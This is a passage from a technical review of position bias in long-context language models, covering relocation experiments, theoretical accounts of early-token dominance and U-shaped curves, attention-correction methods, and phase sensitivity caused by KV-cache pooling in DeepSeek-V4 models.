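The two curves also have different shapes. Qwen-2.5-14B did best with the relevant passage at the start or end. Zehle and Aßenmacher report that this U shape became more severe as the input grew, but the gap between the best and worst positions barely changed. Llama-3.1-8B did worst with the passage at the start, however many passages there were. Its context window holds 128,000 tokens, and even the longest inputs filled only about an eighth of it, so a nearly full window can't explain the weak start. The halfway point that Veseli and colleagues found therefore doesn't hold for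 every model and task.

Behera and colleagues also found different curves in models with different architectures. *Lost at the End* (2026) tested Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that takes both images and text, on answering questions about images using ten text passages. Its accuracy was 45.2 percent with the relevant passage first, 32.3 percent with it in the middle and 28.6 percent with it last. Moving important passages to the end, which suits Llama-3.1-8B, would therefore put them where this model was least accurate.

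### Inputs of 100,000 tokens and more

In *Not All Needles Are Found*, Ebrahimzadeh and Salili (2026) ran relocation tests on much longer inputs. They inserted a paragraph of invented facts into text from Balzac's *La Comédie Humaine* and asked 30 questions, some about facts stated outright and some that required inference. They repeated this at ten depths and ten input lengths for each of four models. The longest input they used was 128,000 tokens for DeepSeek-V3.2, about 175,000 for Claude Haiku 4.5, 272,000 for GPT-5-mini and a million for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

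Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3.2 recalled stated facts almost perfectly at every depth. GPT-5-mini's recall dropped to about 80 percent when the facts were halfway through the text. Claude Haiku 4.5 had the clearest U shape, and its accuracy on inference questions fell to nearly 50 percent in the middle. Some commercial models of 2025 therefore still had a dip in the middle, while others handled even longer inputs without one.

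The instructions also affected the results. When the prompt told the models not to make anything up, GPT-5-mini often replied that the text did not mention a fact that was there. This happened mostly when the input exceeded 60 percent of the maximum length and the facts were in the middle or later part. A lawyer who adds such an instruction as a precaution might be told that a contract has no termination clause when it does.

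The study has important limits. It used one body of fiction and repeated a small set of questions. Ebrahimzadeh and Salili shortened the text by summarising parts of it, so inputs of different lengths also differed in wording. The published curves are smoothed averages over all ten lengths. The inserted paragraph kept the facts together, and some models did much worse when the facts were scattered through the text. The researchers also chose cheaper models that companies use for high volumes of work, so the results do not show how the most capable models of the time would have done.

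Two other studies suggest that the task matters at these lengths too. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) found no dip in a Claude model, even with 97.5 percent of its window full, when each question named a drug, a target and a test that together identified a single answer. The task resembles the random-identifier task of 2023, which Claude-1.3 also handled almost perfectly. *Robustness and Reasoning Fidelity of Large Language Models* (2026) used questions about computer code, and most of its open models did better with the relevant information at the end, particularly for the older language COBOL. With 128,000 tokens of COBOL, Llama-3.1-405B scored only 40 percent when the information was at the start. That fits the loss of primacy that Veseli and colleagues found in nearly full windows.

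Some benchmarks report results by position without moving the same passage between positions, so their results cannot separate the effect of position from the effect of the material. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *MGAL*, tested twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4, on United Nations reports of up to 128,000 tokens. When the models had to choose a missing sentence, they made the most errors if it came from early in the text. But the early and late sentences were different, and the early ones may have been harder to identify. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026) reports a dip in performance in the middle of user histories of around 400,000 tokens or more, but the information was not equally easy to use. Facts that appeared early had more chances to come up again later.

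Searches of the preprint literature up to early December 2026 found no relocation test of the newest frontier models at 100,000 tokens or more. Such tests may exist elsewhere, and AI companies may run them privately. Cost is one obstacle. Veseli and colleagues estimated the cost of running their full set of experiments on GPT-4 Turbo at about $10,000. The results that companies publish with new models may not fill the gap. Zhang and colleagues looked for seven well-known families of long-context benchmarks in the main results tables of four recent flagship releases from Chinese companies and found none.

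## Explanations from theory and from inside the models

The relocation tests produced position curves of several shapes, though nearly all the models tested were decoder-only transformers. Theories of position bias focus on four parts of that architecture.

A transformer turns each token into a vector (a long list of numbers) and updates the vectors in a series of layers. Attention is the part of a layer that moves information between tokens. For each token, attention scores the tokens available to that token, converts the scores into positive weights that add up to 1, and takes a weighted average of the scored tokens' vectors.

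The causal mask lets each token attend only to itself and earlier tokens. Without it, a model in training could use the tokens it is supposed to predict. According to *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025), for a long time researchers did little work on how the mask changes the flow of information.

A residual connection adds the result of attention to the token's existing vector, so the token keeps some of the information it already held. Positional encoding gives attention information about token order. The ALiBi method lowers a token's attention score in proportion to its distance from the token attending to it. The RoPE method rotates the vectors that attention compares by an angle that depends on each token's position, which makes the score depend on the distance between the two tokens.

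The model begins its answer from the vector of the last input token. The words "six months" on page 45 of the lawyer's contract can therefore affect the answer only if attention carries information about them to that token, either directly or through tokens in between.

### Why stacked layers favour the first token

In *On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers*, Wu, Wang and colleagues (2025) treated the causal mask as a directed graph. Each token is a node, with an arrow to every token that may attend to it. A two-step path is a route through two layers. The first token has a path to every other token, while the last has a path only to itself.

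To calculate how much one token contributes to another, Wu and colleagues multiplied the attention weights along each path and added up the results for all paths. Four tokens and two layers are enough to see what happens. Suppose that attention is uniform, so each token gives equal weight to every token it can see:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token 1 draws on | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
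| Token 2 draws on | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |
| Token 3 draws on | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |
| Token 4 draws on | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |

After one layer, token 4 is an equal mixture of all four tokens. In the second layer it averages the four updated vectors, and every one of those already contains some of token 1. The shares in token 4 are now:

- Token 1: 1/4 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 25/48, or 0.52
- Token 2: 1/4 × (1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4) = 13/48, or 0.27
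- Token 3: 1/4 × (1/3 + 1/4) = 7/48, or 0.15
- Token 4: 1/4 × 1/4 = 3/48, or 0.06

Token 1 has the largest share simply because it has the most routes to the end.

Additional layers strengthen this effect. Token 1 can attend only to itself, so whatever share reaches it stays there. The softmax function, which converts scores into weights, never produces a weight of exactly zero, so every later token draws at least a small share ε from token 1 in every layer. Wu and colleagues proved that, in a network with attention but no residual connections, the contribution of any later token *j* after *t* layers is at most

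C(1 − (*j* − 1)ε)^*t*

where C is a constant. This bound shrinks towards zero as layers accumulate, and in the limit the first token supplies everything. The proof assumes that the network's weights stay within fixed limits, but it holds whatever the text says. In the four-token example, token 1's share reaches 0.997 after ten layers.

Positional encoding counteracts this drift but does not stop it. Wu and colleagues analysed a penalty like ALiBi's, with strength *m*, and found that after *t* layers the token with the most influence on the last one is about *t*/(e^*m* − 1) positions before it. With *t* = 24 and *m* = 0.1, that distance is about 228 tokens. Doubling the number of layers doubles the distance, and a stronger penalty shortens it.

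Pretrained models do not collapse onto their first token. If they did, they could hardly answer questions. Wu and colleagues left this discrepancy between theory and practice as an open problem.

### What residual connections change

Residual connections were missing from the proof. They can be added to the four-token example by letting each token keep a fraction 1 − α of its own vector in every layer and take the fraction α from attention. If M is the table of attention weights and I leaves every token unchanged, one layer is now

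N = (1 − α)I + αM

With α = 1/2, two layers give N² = (I + 2M + M²)/4. Token 4's share of its own final vector is then (1 + 2/4 + 3/48)/4 = 0.39, compared with 0.06 without residual connections. These are the shares in token 4 for several depths and values of α:

| Layers | Fraction from attention (α) | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.52 | 0.27 | 0.15 | 0.06 |
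| 2 | 0.5 | 0.26 | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.39 |
| 10 | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.09 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.13 | 0.46 |

In the second row, both the first and last tokens have an advantage, but in the third only the first does. A residual connection therefore doesn't prevent the collapse by itself. Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, proved a general version of this result under assumptions similar to those of Wu and colleagues. Later tokens keep some influence if the fractions from attention add up to a finite total over infinitely many layers, but the first token ends up with all of it if the total grows without limit. In the example, ten layers at 0.5 add up to 5, while ten layers at 0.1 add up to 1.

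Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, used the same uniform attention to describe a network before training. When the weights are random, a token has no reason to score one earlier token above another, so its attention is close to uniform. RoPE makes no difference at this stage, because rotating a random vector gives another random vector. For an input of many tokens and a network of *H* layers without residual connections, the influence of a token at relative position *x* (0 for the start, 1 for the end) is

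ρ(*x*) = (ln 1/*x*)^(*H* − 1) / (*H* − 1)!

The formula rises without limit towards the start. Residual connections add a spike at the very last token.

To check this, Chowdhury measured how strongly a small change in each input token altered the last token's final vector in Qwen2-0.5B, a model with 24 layers and half a billion parameters. With random weights and 2,048 tokens, the model already had a U-shaped sensitivity profile. The profile's rank correlation with the theory was 0.99, and the correlation between versions with and without RoPE was also 0.99. A model therefore doesn't need training to be more sensitive to the two ends of its input.

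However, the late advantage in this theory is narrower than the one in relocation tests. Only the last token has it, and influence falls steadily from the start across all the other tokens. In Liu and colleagues' Wikipedia task, the question came after the passages, so the last token was never part of a passage. The last token's advantage therefore can't explain why GPT-3.5-Turbo did better when the relevant passage was twentieth than when it was tenth.

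Duerinckx, Geshkovski and Rossi (2026), in *Kinetic theory for Transformers and the lost-in-the-middle phenomenon*, studied a simplified transformer in which an ALiBi-style factor favours recent tokens. They proved that the chance of recovering a token from the final state is U-shaped in the token's position, with a single lowest point. The mask produces the early advantage and the positional factor produces the late one. The proof assumes random tokens and a network that is shallow relative to the strength of its attention. Recovery is also barely better than guessing, because the part that depends on position shrinks in inverse proportion to input length. The result shows that these two mechanisms are enough to create a U shape, but does not establish how large it would be in a model that can retrieve information.

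Herasimchyk and colleagues measured the relative contributions of attention and the residual connection at each layer of ten pretrained models with 3 to 176 billion parameters. They used these measurements to predict the influence of each input position, then compared the predictions with measured influence on 256-token inputs from three text collections. They defined the error as the average distance that influence would have to move to turn the predicted distribution into the measured one, as a fraction of the input's length. The error averaged 0.62 for the theory without residual connections, 0.60 when attention and the residual connection were assumed to contribute equally, and 0.09 with their measured contributions.

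For the five models with ALiBi, the predictions used no information about the content of the text. Predictions for the five RoPE models required trained attention patterns averaged over many texts, so some of their close fit may reflect what the models had learned. The measured fractions came from trained models in every case, so this account describes how information flows after training, while Chowdhury's covers the stage before training.

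Because a good fit shows only correlation, Herasimchyk and colleagues also ran an intervention. In six models, they multiplied the output of attention by 0.8 or 1.2 in every layer and predicted whether the influence of the first and last 26 tokens would rise or fall. The measured changes matched all 24 predictions in direction, but four were too small to distinguish from zero, and most were smaller than predicted. This is fairly strong evidence that the balance between attention and residual connections affects which positions influence the output. Neither Chowdhury nor Herasimchyk and colleagues moved a relevant passage and scored the answers, so it remains untested whether this balance also affects accuracy.

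These mechanisms also do not guarantee a U shape. Herasimchyk and colleagues give a three-token example that satisfies their assumptions, but in which the middle token has the most influence.

### What training makes of the starting point

In *Lost in the Middle: An Emergent Property from Information Retrieval Demands in LLMs*, Salvatore, Wang and Zhang (2025) attribute much of position bias to what a model has to recall during training. They trained GPT-2 Small, GPT-2 Large and Llama-3.2 1B from scratch on two tasks borrowed from research on human memory. Each input was a list of 64 random nouns.

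In the first task, free recall, the model had to repeat the whole list in any order, so every position mattered equally. All three models recalled the lists almost perfectly but tended to begin with the first items. In the second task, running span, the model had to repeat only the last one to seven items, and recall was better for items nearer the end. When Salvatore and colleagues trained the models on both tasks together, the two GPT-2 models developed U-shaped accuracy curves. Llama-3.2 1B still recalled almost everything, but it now began its answers from both ends of the list.

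The experiment changed the training task but kept the architecture the same, so it shows that training demands can cause a late advantage. The free recall task favoured no position, so the early advantage needs more explanation. Salvatore and colleagues therefore trained two other kinds of network on that task. A recurrent network, which reads a list one item at a time, also favoured the start. T5, which like Flan-UL2 is an encoder-decoder model that reads in both directions, had a flat curve and was about equally likely to begin its recall anywhere. These results fit the idea that one-way processing favours early items, but T5 and the recurrent network also differ in other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of reading direction.

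They also intervened on attention sinks, which are tokens, usually at the very start, that attract much attention regardless of their meaning. Disabling the layers with strong sinks lowered accuracy on free recall, most of all for the first item, but made no significant difference to running span. In the combined task, the GPT-2 models' recall curves lost their U shape. Disabling whole layers may also remove other functions, but a control helps address this concern. Disrupting attention to the first token reduced recall across the whole list, while disrupting attention to other positions reduced it only locally.

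These results conflict with the strongest version of the architectural account. Chowdhury calls the dip in the middle a "structural inevitability" of deep transformers that read in one direction. Yet Llama-3.2 1B, which has a causal mask and residual connections, learned to recall lists almost perfectly from every position. The two models in Zehle and Aßenmacher's relocation test both have a causal mask, residual connections and RoPE, but only one had a U-shaped curve, so these features can't by themselves explain the difference.

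The weaker claim, that architecture sets a starting point that training modifies, fits the evidence better. In Chowdhury's comparison, the ratio between the highest and lowest points of Qwen2-0.5B's profile grew from roughly 100 to roughly 1,000 during pretraining, so training did not flatten the profile. But it did spread the advantage at the end of the input from the last token to the final 10 to 15 percent, and it created new peaks where one document ended and another began. On this evidence, much of the advantage of a late passage is learned.

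Wu and colleagues' own experiments support the same reading. They trained small attention-only networks to find the label of one item among eight. When the answer was equally likely to appear at any position in the training examples, deeper networks favoured early positions more strongly. When the answer was always first or last, two-layer networks with positional encoding developed a dip in performance at middle positions. The other placements they tried did not produce this dip.

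A model with a steep influence profile can also have a flat position curve. Influence measures how much the output changes when a token changes slightly, whereas accuracy depends on whether the right answer is the most probable one. A fact on page 45 may affect the last token less than the same fact on page 2 and still be enough to produce "six months". On an easy task, the model can therefore answer correctly wherever the fact appears. If similar clauses competed for attention, the same difference in influence might cause errors, although none of these experiments tested that.

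The training account also has a gap. Salvatore and colleagues showed that a mixture of two demands can produce a U shape, but they did not measure whether ordinary pretraining text creates such a mixture. Their data consisted of random lists, and a model trained on billions of web pages might face a different balance.

### Measuring attention and changing it

Other researchers have measured the attention weights of trained models as they answer questions. In *Found in the Middle*, Hsieh, Chuang and colleagues (2024) repeated the 2023 experiment on Vicuna-7B with twenty Wikipedia passages and examined the questions the model got wrong when the relevant passage was tenth. Average attention was high for passages at the start and end of the input and lower in between, and this pattern remained when they shuffled the passages. In 74 percent of the wrong answers, the passage whose wording best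 matched the answer was in the half that received more attention.

That is a correlation, and attention could simply accompany whatever makes a model use one passage instead of another. Hsieh and colleagues went on to separate the effect of position from that of relevance. They assumed that

attention = relevance + position bias + noise

and placed the same dummy passage at each position to estimate the bias. Subtracting the dummy's attention leaves an estimate of relevance.

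Suppose, with invented numbers, that the definitions clause at the start of the contract receives 0.06 of the model's attention and the termination clause in the middle receives 0.04. A dummy clause receives 0.05 when placed at the start and 0.01 when placed in the middle. Subtracting the dummy clause's scores leaves 0.01 for the definitions clause and 0.03 for the termination clause, which now has the higher score.

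When the relevant passage was in the middle of twenty, the uncorrected attention weights ranked it in the top three 21 percent of the time, compared with 68 percent for the corrected weights. The model's attention therefore contained information about relevance that its bias toward the ends of the input had obscured.

Hsieh and colleagues then changed the attention weights while the model was answering. Across two models and two sets of questions, this raised accuracy by 6 to 15 points when the relevant passage was in the middle, which shows that attention affects the answers. The result is weaker evidence that position bias in attention caused the whole dip, because the method gives each passage attention according to its estimated relevance. This removes the preference for certain positions but also boosts passages that look relevant. Accuracy rose in 22 of the 24 combinations of model,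 data and position, including many where the passage was already well placed, and the boost may explain part of that gain. The method also needs extra runs of the model for each position. Hsieh and colleagues did not settle the root cause of the attention pattern.

Yi, Ling and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Basin*, found that models given a series of documents or worked examples attend more to the items at both ends than to those in the middle. Their method reorders the documents rather than altering attention. The earlier version, *Attention Basin* (2025), describes measuring which positions a model attends to most, then putting the documents that best match the question in those positions. Yi and colleagues report substantial improvements across ten models, on questions that require several documents and on tasks with worked examples.

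Reordering documents exploits the bias without removing it. It works only if the system can identify the relevant documents before the model reads them, and if their order carries no meaning. It therefore suits clauses retrieved from many contracts better than clauses from a single contract. Because reordering changes the order of the documents, the gains confirm that order affects the model's performance but can't establish that attention is the reason.

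Some methods use the model's own attention to order the documents in its context. Attention sorting, which Peysakhovich and Lerer introduced in 2023, measures how much attention each document receives as the model begins its answer, moves the most-attended documents to the end, and repeats the process several times. *Position Bias Correction Is Insufficient for One-Pass Attention Sorting* (Tang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the repetition is necessary only because position bias distorts the first measurement. If so, a single pass should be enough once the bias is corrected.

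An automated research system designed and ran the experiment on two models from the Llama-2 family. Each input had about 28,000 tokens and roughly 166 documents, one of which contained the answer. These are the accuracies in percent over 600 questions:

| Model | No sorting | One pass | One corrected pass | Five passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-32K-Instruct | 72.8 | 94.8 | 94.8 | 95.5 |
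| YaRN-Llama-2-7B-64K | 35.8 | 47.2 | 55.8 | 70.7 |

On the first model, one pass already moved the relevant document almost to the end, leaving nothing for the correction to fix. On the second model, which strongly favours recent text, the correction closed only 37 percent of the gap between one pass and five. Tang and colleagues also tuned their method on the same questions they used for the final scores, which should have made the correction look better than it was.

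The test estimates the bias in one way, from the attention that the other documents in the same input receive, and a better estimate might close more of the gap. Another possibility is that the attention a document receives depends on its neighbours as well as on its own position and relevance, in which case simple subtraction could not recover the right order. The experiment doesn't separate these possibilities.

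### What the theories predict for a large trained model

Larger transformers usually have more layers (28 in Qwen2.5-7B and 80 in Qwen2.5-72B). The attention-only theory of Wu and colleagues therefore implies that Qwen2.5-72B should depend much more heavily on the start of its input than Qwen2.5-7B does. The larger model's measured influence profile does not show this shift, and the small gaps that Li and colleagues found in large models give no sign of a growing preference for the start either.

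Chowdhury's theory predicts that the U shape in influence will persist in a large model unless training specifically counteracts it. Herasimchyk and colleagues' prediction is more flexible, because the shape depends on fractions that anyone with the model's weights can measure. Their longer test, with 2,048 tokens, also found peaks at both ends, whose heights varied between models. Neither theory predicts how many questions a model will get wrong, so a relocation test that found a flat curve in a new model would not contradict either theory.

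If Salvatore and colleagues are right, a model's accuracy at each position should depend on which parts of the input it had to use in training. A large model that often had to retrieve information from every part of long inputs could have a nearly flat position curve, while one that mostly needed recent text should do best with information near the end. The small gaps in recent models are consistent with this, but companies rarely publish enough about their training data for outsiders to check it.

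None of these theories includes a context window, so they don't explain why the advantage of being at the start faded in Veseli and colleagues' experiment once the input filled more than half the window. They also assume that a model keeps a separate vector for every token. Some recent models compress their stored context instead, and this compression is another way position can affect the answer.

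To separate these accounts, researchers would need to train the same large architecture on datasets that place the relevant information differently, then measure how a passage's influence and the model's accuracy change as the passage moves. Salvatore and colleagues did something close to this, but with models of up to about a billion parameters and lists of 64 items, which are much shorter than a ninety-page contract.

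## Accuracy that changes when the text shifts by a few tokens

Each layer of a transformer computes a key and a value for every token in the text. Attention takes a weighted average of the values, using the keys to set the weights. The model stores the keys and values in a KV cache so it doesn't have to recompute them for each new token it writes. The cache grows with the input, and for long inputs its size limits how many requests the hardware can handle.

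*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company's open models, describes a way to shrink the cache. With a million tokens of input, DeepSeek-V4-Pro needs a tenth of the cache that DeepSeek-V3.2 does. Earlier DeepSeek models shrank each token's entry but still kept one entry per token, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka explains. DeepSeek-V4 also pools neighbouring tokens into shared entries. Some layers make one entry for every 4 tokens and others make one for every 128, and the most recent tokens also keep individual entries.

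Pooling saves memory but makes details of individual tokens harder to recover (*The Evolution of Attention in Large Language Models*, 2026). If the question comes after the document, the model also has to pool the text before processing the question, so the question can't influence which details are kept.

Zhu, Yi and colleagues at ByteDance's Seed research group showed in *Periodic Weak Spots* (September 2026) that the information a model can recover depends on where the boundaries between the pooled blocks fall. They found that moving the same information by a token or two could change accuracy by up to 40 percentage points.

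### Stride and phase

The stride is the number of tokens from the start of one block to the start of the next. A token's phase is the remainder when its position, counted from zero, is divided by the stride. With a stride of four, the token at position 104 has phase 0 and the token at position 107 has phase 3.

Suppose the lawyer's contract contains the sentence "The notice period is six months." Each word and the full stop is one token, and "The" is at position 100. A slash marks a boundary between blocks, and dots stand for neighbouring text:

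| Tokens added before the sentence | How the blocks divide it | Phase of "six" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The notice period is / six months . … | 0 |
| 1 | … The notice period / is six months . | 1 |
| 2 | … … The notice / period is six months / . … | 2 |
| 3 | … … … The / notice period is six / months . … | 3 |
| 4 | The notice period is / six months . … | 0 |

One extra token before the contract puts "is" in the same block as "six months". Three extra tokens separate "six" from "months", and a fourth restores the original grouping. Adding a word to the instructions above the contract can cause such a shift, even though the contract's wording stays the same.

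The actual blocks in DeepSeek-V4 overlap. Each entry also draws on the four tokens before its own four, so every token contributes to two entries. The arrangement still repeats every four tokens.

### A completion that flips every two tokens

Zhu and colleagues first tested DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base, the smaller V4 model before post-training (the stage that turns a base model into an assistant). They gave it the start of a file from DeepSeek-V4's own code, cut off after the letters "FP" in the name of a number format. The correct continuation is "8", because the function converts numbers to the 8-bit format FP8. Continuing with "32" would duplicate another conversion and skip the rounding the function is meant to do.

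They then put a decorative comment at the top of the file and lengthened it by one "=" sign at a time, from 24 to 39 tokens. These are the results for the first eight lengths, where P is the probability the model gave to each continuation:

| Comment length | 24 | 25 | 26 | 27 | 28 | 29 | 30 | 31 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred continuation | 32 | 32 | 8 | 8 | 32 | 32 | 8 | 8 |
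| P(8) − P(32) | −0.79 | −0.64 | +0.59 | +0.91 | −0.25 | −0.04 | +0.83 | +0.93 |

The same cycle continued through all sixteen lengths, so the model was wrong half the time. Across four comment styles, 60 of 64 inputs fitted the pattern.

DeepSeek-V3.1-Base, which keeps one entry per token, preferred "32" on 4 of the same 64 inputs, compared with 28 for the V4 model. Those four errors had small margins and did not recur at regular intervals. With the comment in the table, the two models gave "8" almost the same average probability (0.61 for V3.1 and 0.59 for V4), but the V4 model's confidence depended on position.

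The inputs were only about a thousand tokens long, so phase can matter well before a context window fills up. Post-training did not remove the effect. The post-trained DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered correctly at only one in every four lengths with two of the comment styles. Its successor, DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, alternated between right and wrong answers with every added token in three of the styles. Zhu and colleagues found similar reversals in a shell script and a database query. These few examples can't show how often programmers would encounter the problem.

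### Measuring the effect at 128,000 tokens

To measure this systematically, Zhu and colleagues built 128,000-token prompts containing 16,000 key-value pairs, much like the random-identifier task of 2023. Each key and value was a single, fairly uncommon token. About 63,000 tokens of padding came before the list, and the target was the 249th pair, so it was near the middle of the prompt.

They sorted the prompts into eight groups by the remainder when the target key's position is divided by eight, which covers two full cycles of a stride of four. The average position was token 64,000 in every group, with the same spread of about five tokens around it, and the question stayed in the same place. Depth in the input therefore can't explain differences between the groups. The models answered directly, without reasoning first. These are the accuracies in percent, with the best-worst gap in percentage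 points:

| Model | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| V4-Flash-Base | 43.8 | 69.5 | 66.0 | 29.7 | 44.9 | 69.9 | 64.5 | 32.8 | 40.2 |
| V4-Flash, post-trained | 80.5 | 88.7 | 98.0 | 96.5 | 81.3 | 90.2 | 99.6 | 96.1 | 19.1 |
| V4-Pro-Base | 60.9 | 88.3 | 78.9 | 56.3 | 62.5 | 91.0 | 80.5 | 58.2 | 34.8 |
| V4-Pro, post-trained | 78.1 | 89.8 | 91.4 | 77.3 | 77.3 | 89.5 | 92.2 | 79.7 | 14.8 |
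| V4.1-Flash, post-trained | 95.0 | 89.2 | 95.1 | 89.7 | 94.7 | 90.3 | 95.3 | 89.7 | 6.1 |

In the V4 models, the results in columns 0 to 3 nearly repeat in columns 4 to 7, as a stride of four predicts. Chance contributes little to the large gaps, because each V4 figure comes from 256 prompts and combining the groups that share a phase only reduces the largest gap from 40.2 to 38.5 points. V4.1-Flash has a stride of two, and its accuracy alternates from one column to the next. Its gap is small but unlikely to be due to chance, because each of its groups had 2,560 prompts.

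Post-training roughly halved the gaps but also changed which phases were weak. Phase 3 was the worst for V4-Flash before post-training and among the best afterwards, so developers can't assume that a weak phase in one version of a model will be weak in the next.

The post-trained V4-Flash and V4.1-Flash averaged 91.4 and 92.4 percent, so a benchmark that reported only averages would rate them almost equal. But at their worst positions they scored 80.5 and 89.2 percent. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) describes a simpler pooling method, in which blocks no longer overlap and pooling no longer encodes each token's position within its block. The company says it made these changes for simplicity and training efficiency. The newer model differs in many other ways, so the comparison can't show which change reduced the gap between average and worst-position scores. Its cache still takes only about a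 quarter of the memory per token that V4-Flash needs, partly because layers share entries and store them with fewer bits.

### Evidence that pooling is the cause

The comparison with V3.1 suggests that pooling is the cause, but V3.1 and V4 also differ in their training and much of their architecture. Zhu and colleagues therefore trained small models from scratch, all based on the 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen3. Twenty-three pooled their caches in various ways, and three used ordinary attention. Each model received 64 animals paired with human names and had to give the name paired with one animal.

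Across 24 positions, the gaps were 18.7 to 78.0 points in the models with pooling and 3.1 to 6.1 points in those without it. The most telling comparison is between two models that were nearly identical on average (accuracies in percent, gap in points):

| Model | Average accuracy | Worst position | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary attention | 61.1 | 58.4 | 4.3 |
| Pooling in blocks of eight | 59.4 | 9.9 | 71.1 |

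The two models also predicted ordinary text about equally well, so neither this standard training measure nor average accuracy would have revealed the weak spots.

When the researchers kept blocks at eight tokens but changed the stride between block starts to four, six or eight tokens, accuracy rose and fell with a period roughly equal to the stride. They also ruled out an explanation that the DeepSeek test had left open. Shifting the whole list changes the phase of the distractors as well as the target, so the distractors could have caused the effect. The researchers varied the gaps between pairs so that the distractors' phases no longer depended on the target's, and the weak spots remained. Together, these results are strong evidence that pooling can cause phase sensitivity.

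How it does so is less clear. The separation of a key from its value by a block boundary can explain at most part of the variation in accuracy. With non-overlapping blocks of eight, this separation happens only when the key is at phase 7, but in the main model of this kind, accuracy varied by more than 50 points among phases 0 to 6, where key and value always shared a block.

Zhu and colleagues looked for other causes by disabling KV heads, the separate sets of stored keys and values in each layer, one at a time. They replaced what the model read from a head with an average over other prompts, which removed any information about the current list. In a model without pooling, disabling an important head reduced accuracy by similar amounts at every position, but in the models with pooling, some heads mattered mainly at a few phases. DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base has only one KV head per layer, so the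 researchers replaced a layer's whole attention output instead. The effects also varied with phase and repeated every four tokens.

Some heads had learned to give more weight to certain positions in each block. A gate sets how much each token contributes to the pooled entry, and in the main model three heads had gates that gave more weight to early, middle and late tokens. Disabling each of these heads did the most damage near the phases its gate weighted more heavily. Shifting the gates' weightings by one to three positions in five models mostly shifted the pattern of weak phases too. But accuracy at the last phase, where the block boundary separates key from value, stayed below 3 percent, so both gates and boundaries seem to contribute to the weak phases.

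A simplified calculation shows why training might favour such one-sided gates. Suppose a block has two tokens, and its pooled key gives weight *p* to the first and 1 − *p* to the second. A question about the first token then scores *p* against the block, and a question about the second scores 1 − *p*. Attention weights grow with the exponential of the score:

- With an even split, either question gives e^0.5 = 1.65.
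- With all the weight on the first token, the two questions give e^1 = 2.72 and e^0 = 1, an average of 1.86.

When many other blocks compete for attention, favouring one token draws more attention to the right block on average than treating both tokens alike. Zhu and colleagues proved that, in an idealised model, training makes each head converge on one fixed position. The proof doesn't establish that different heads converge on different positions, so some phases could get little coverage.

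This explanation fits non-overlapping blocks best. In small models that used DeepSeek-V4's overlapping blocks, accuracy still varied with phase, but most gates showed little preference for particular phases. Even a plain average of each block's tokens, with no learned gate, left a 19.2-point gap. The exact mechanism in the full-sized DeepSeek models remains unknown.

### Why tests at five depths miss it

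A common long-context test places the relevant passage 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 percent of the way through the input. In a 128,000-token input, those depths are 32,000 tokens apart. Because 32,000 is a multiple of four, a passage placed exactly at each of the first four depths has the same phase. If depth made no difference, V4-Flash-Base would score about 44 percent at all four depths when the passage started at phase 0, and about 70 percent when it started at phase 1. The curve would be flat in both cases, so the effect of phase would not be visible in either one.

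Many tests instead move the passage to the nearest sentence break, so its phase is accidental. With a single passage, a difference between two depths might really be a difference between two phases. If a test asks hundreds of questions at each depth, the phases mix and their effects average out. That probably happened in Li and colleagues' twenty-passage test, where DeepSeek-V4 had only small gaps. Their result is compatible with the larger gaps in Zhu and colleagues' test because the two tests measure different things. To separate the phases, a test has to shift the input by one token at a time.

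### Ordinary documents and other models

Nobody has measured how much phase matters when a model answers questions about ordinary documents. The key-value test is especially hard because the answer is a single token that appears once and has no meaningful connection to the text around it. The meaning of a termination clause is spread over a dozen or more tokens, and the contract may repeat the notice period elsewhere, so the model has more than one chance to recover it. Account numbers, dates and code are more like the test's answers, and the code examples show that real text can be affected too. Reasoning might also help a model recover from a poor first reading, but the retrieval test did not allow it. Zhu and colleagues also ask, but did not test, whether shifting a request by a few tokens could change whether a model refuses it.

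The results apply to models that pool their stored context in fixed blocks. Some designs also keep exact entries for distant tokens, which could compensate for what the pooled entries lose. Companies with closed models seldom publish such details, so outsiders can't tell from the documentation whether a model might have the problem. They can test for it by adding one token at a time to the start of a prompt and checking whether accuracy rises and falls at regular intervals.

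## Tasks whose answer depends on many passages

In nearly all the tests described so far, a single passage held the answer, so one number was enough to record its position. Many questions need more than one passage. The termination clause in the lawyer's contract might require "the Standard Period" of notice, while a definition forty pages earlier sets that period at six months. Or the lawyer might ask whether most of 2,000 short contracts favour the buyer, and the answer would depend on all of them.

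If one of twenty passages is relevant, it can be in any of 20 places. Two relevant passages can be in 190 different pairs of places, three in 1,140 sets of places, and four in 4,845. Averaging the positions loses most of these differences. For example, passages in 10th and 11th place have the same average position as passages in 1st and 20th place, but the first pair is adjacent and the second pair is as far apart as possible. Order also matters, since a definition may come before or after the clause that uses it. When every item is relevant, so does coverage, which is how many of the items the model takes into account.

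### Distance between relevant passages

Baker, Raut and colleagues (2024), in *Lost in the Middle, and In-Between*, adapted the 2023 experiment to questions that require two to four documents out of twenty. They tried eight or nine placements for each question, five with the relevant documents side by side and the rest with distractors between them. GPT-3.5-Turbo and a small MPT model generally did better when the relevant documents were adjacent. Prompting these two models to reason step by step raised accuracy in most cases, but the differences between placements remained. Four relevant documents can be placed among twenty in 4,845 ways, so testing eight or nine placements can show that spacing matters but not much about how it matters.

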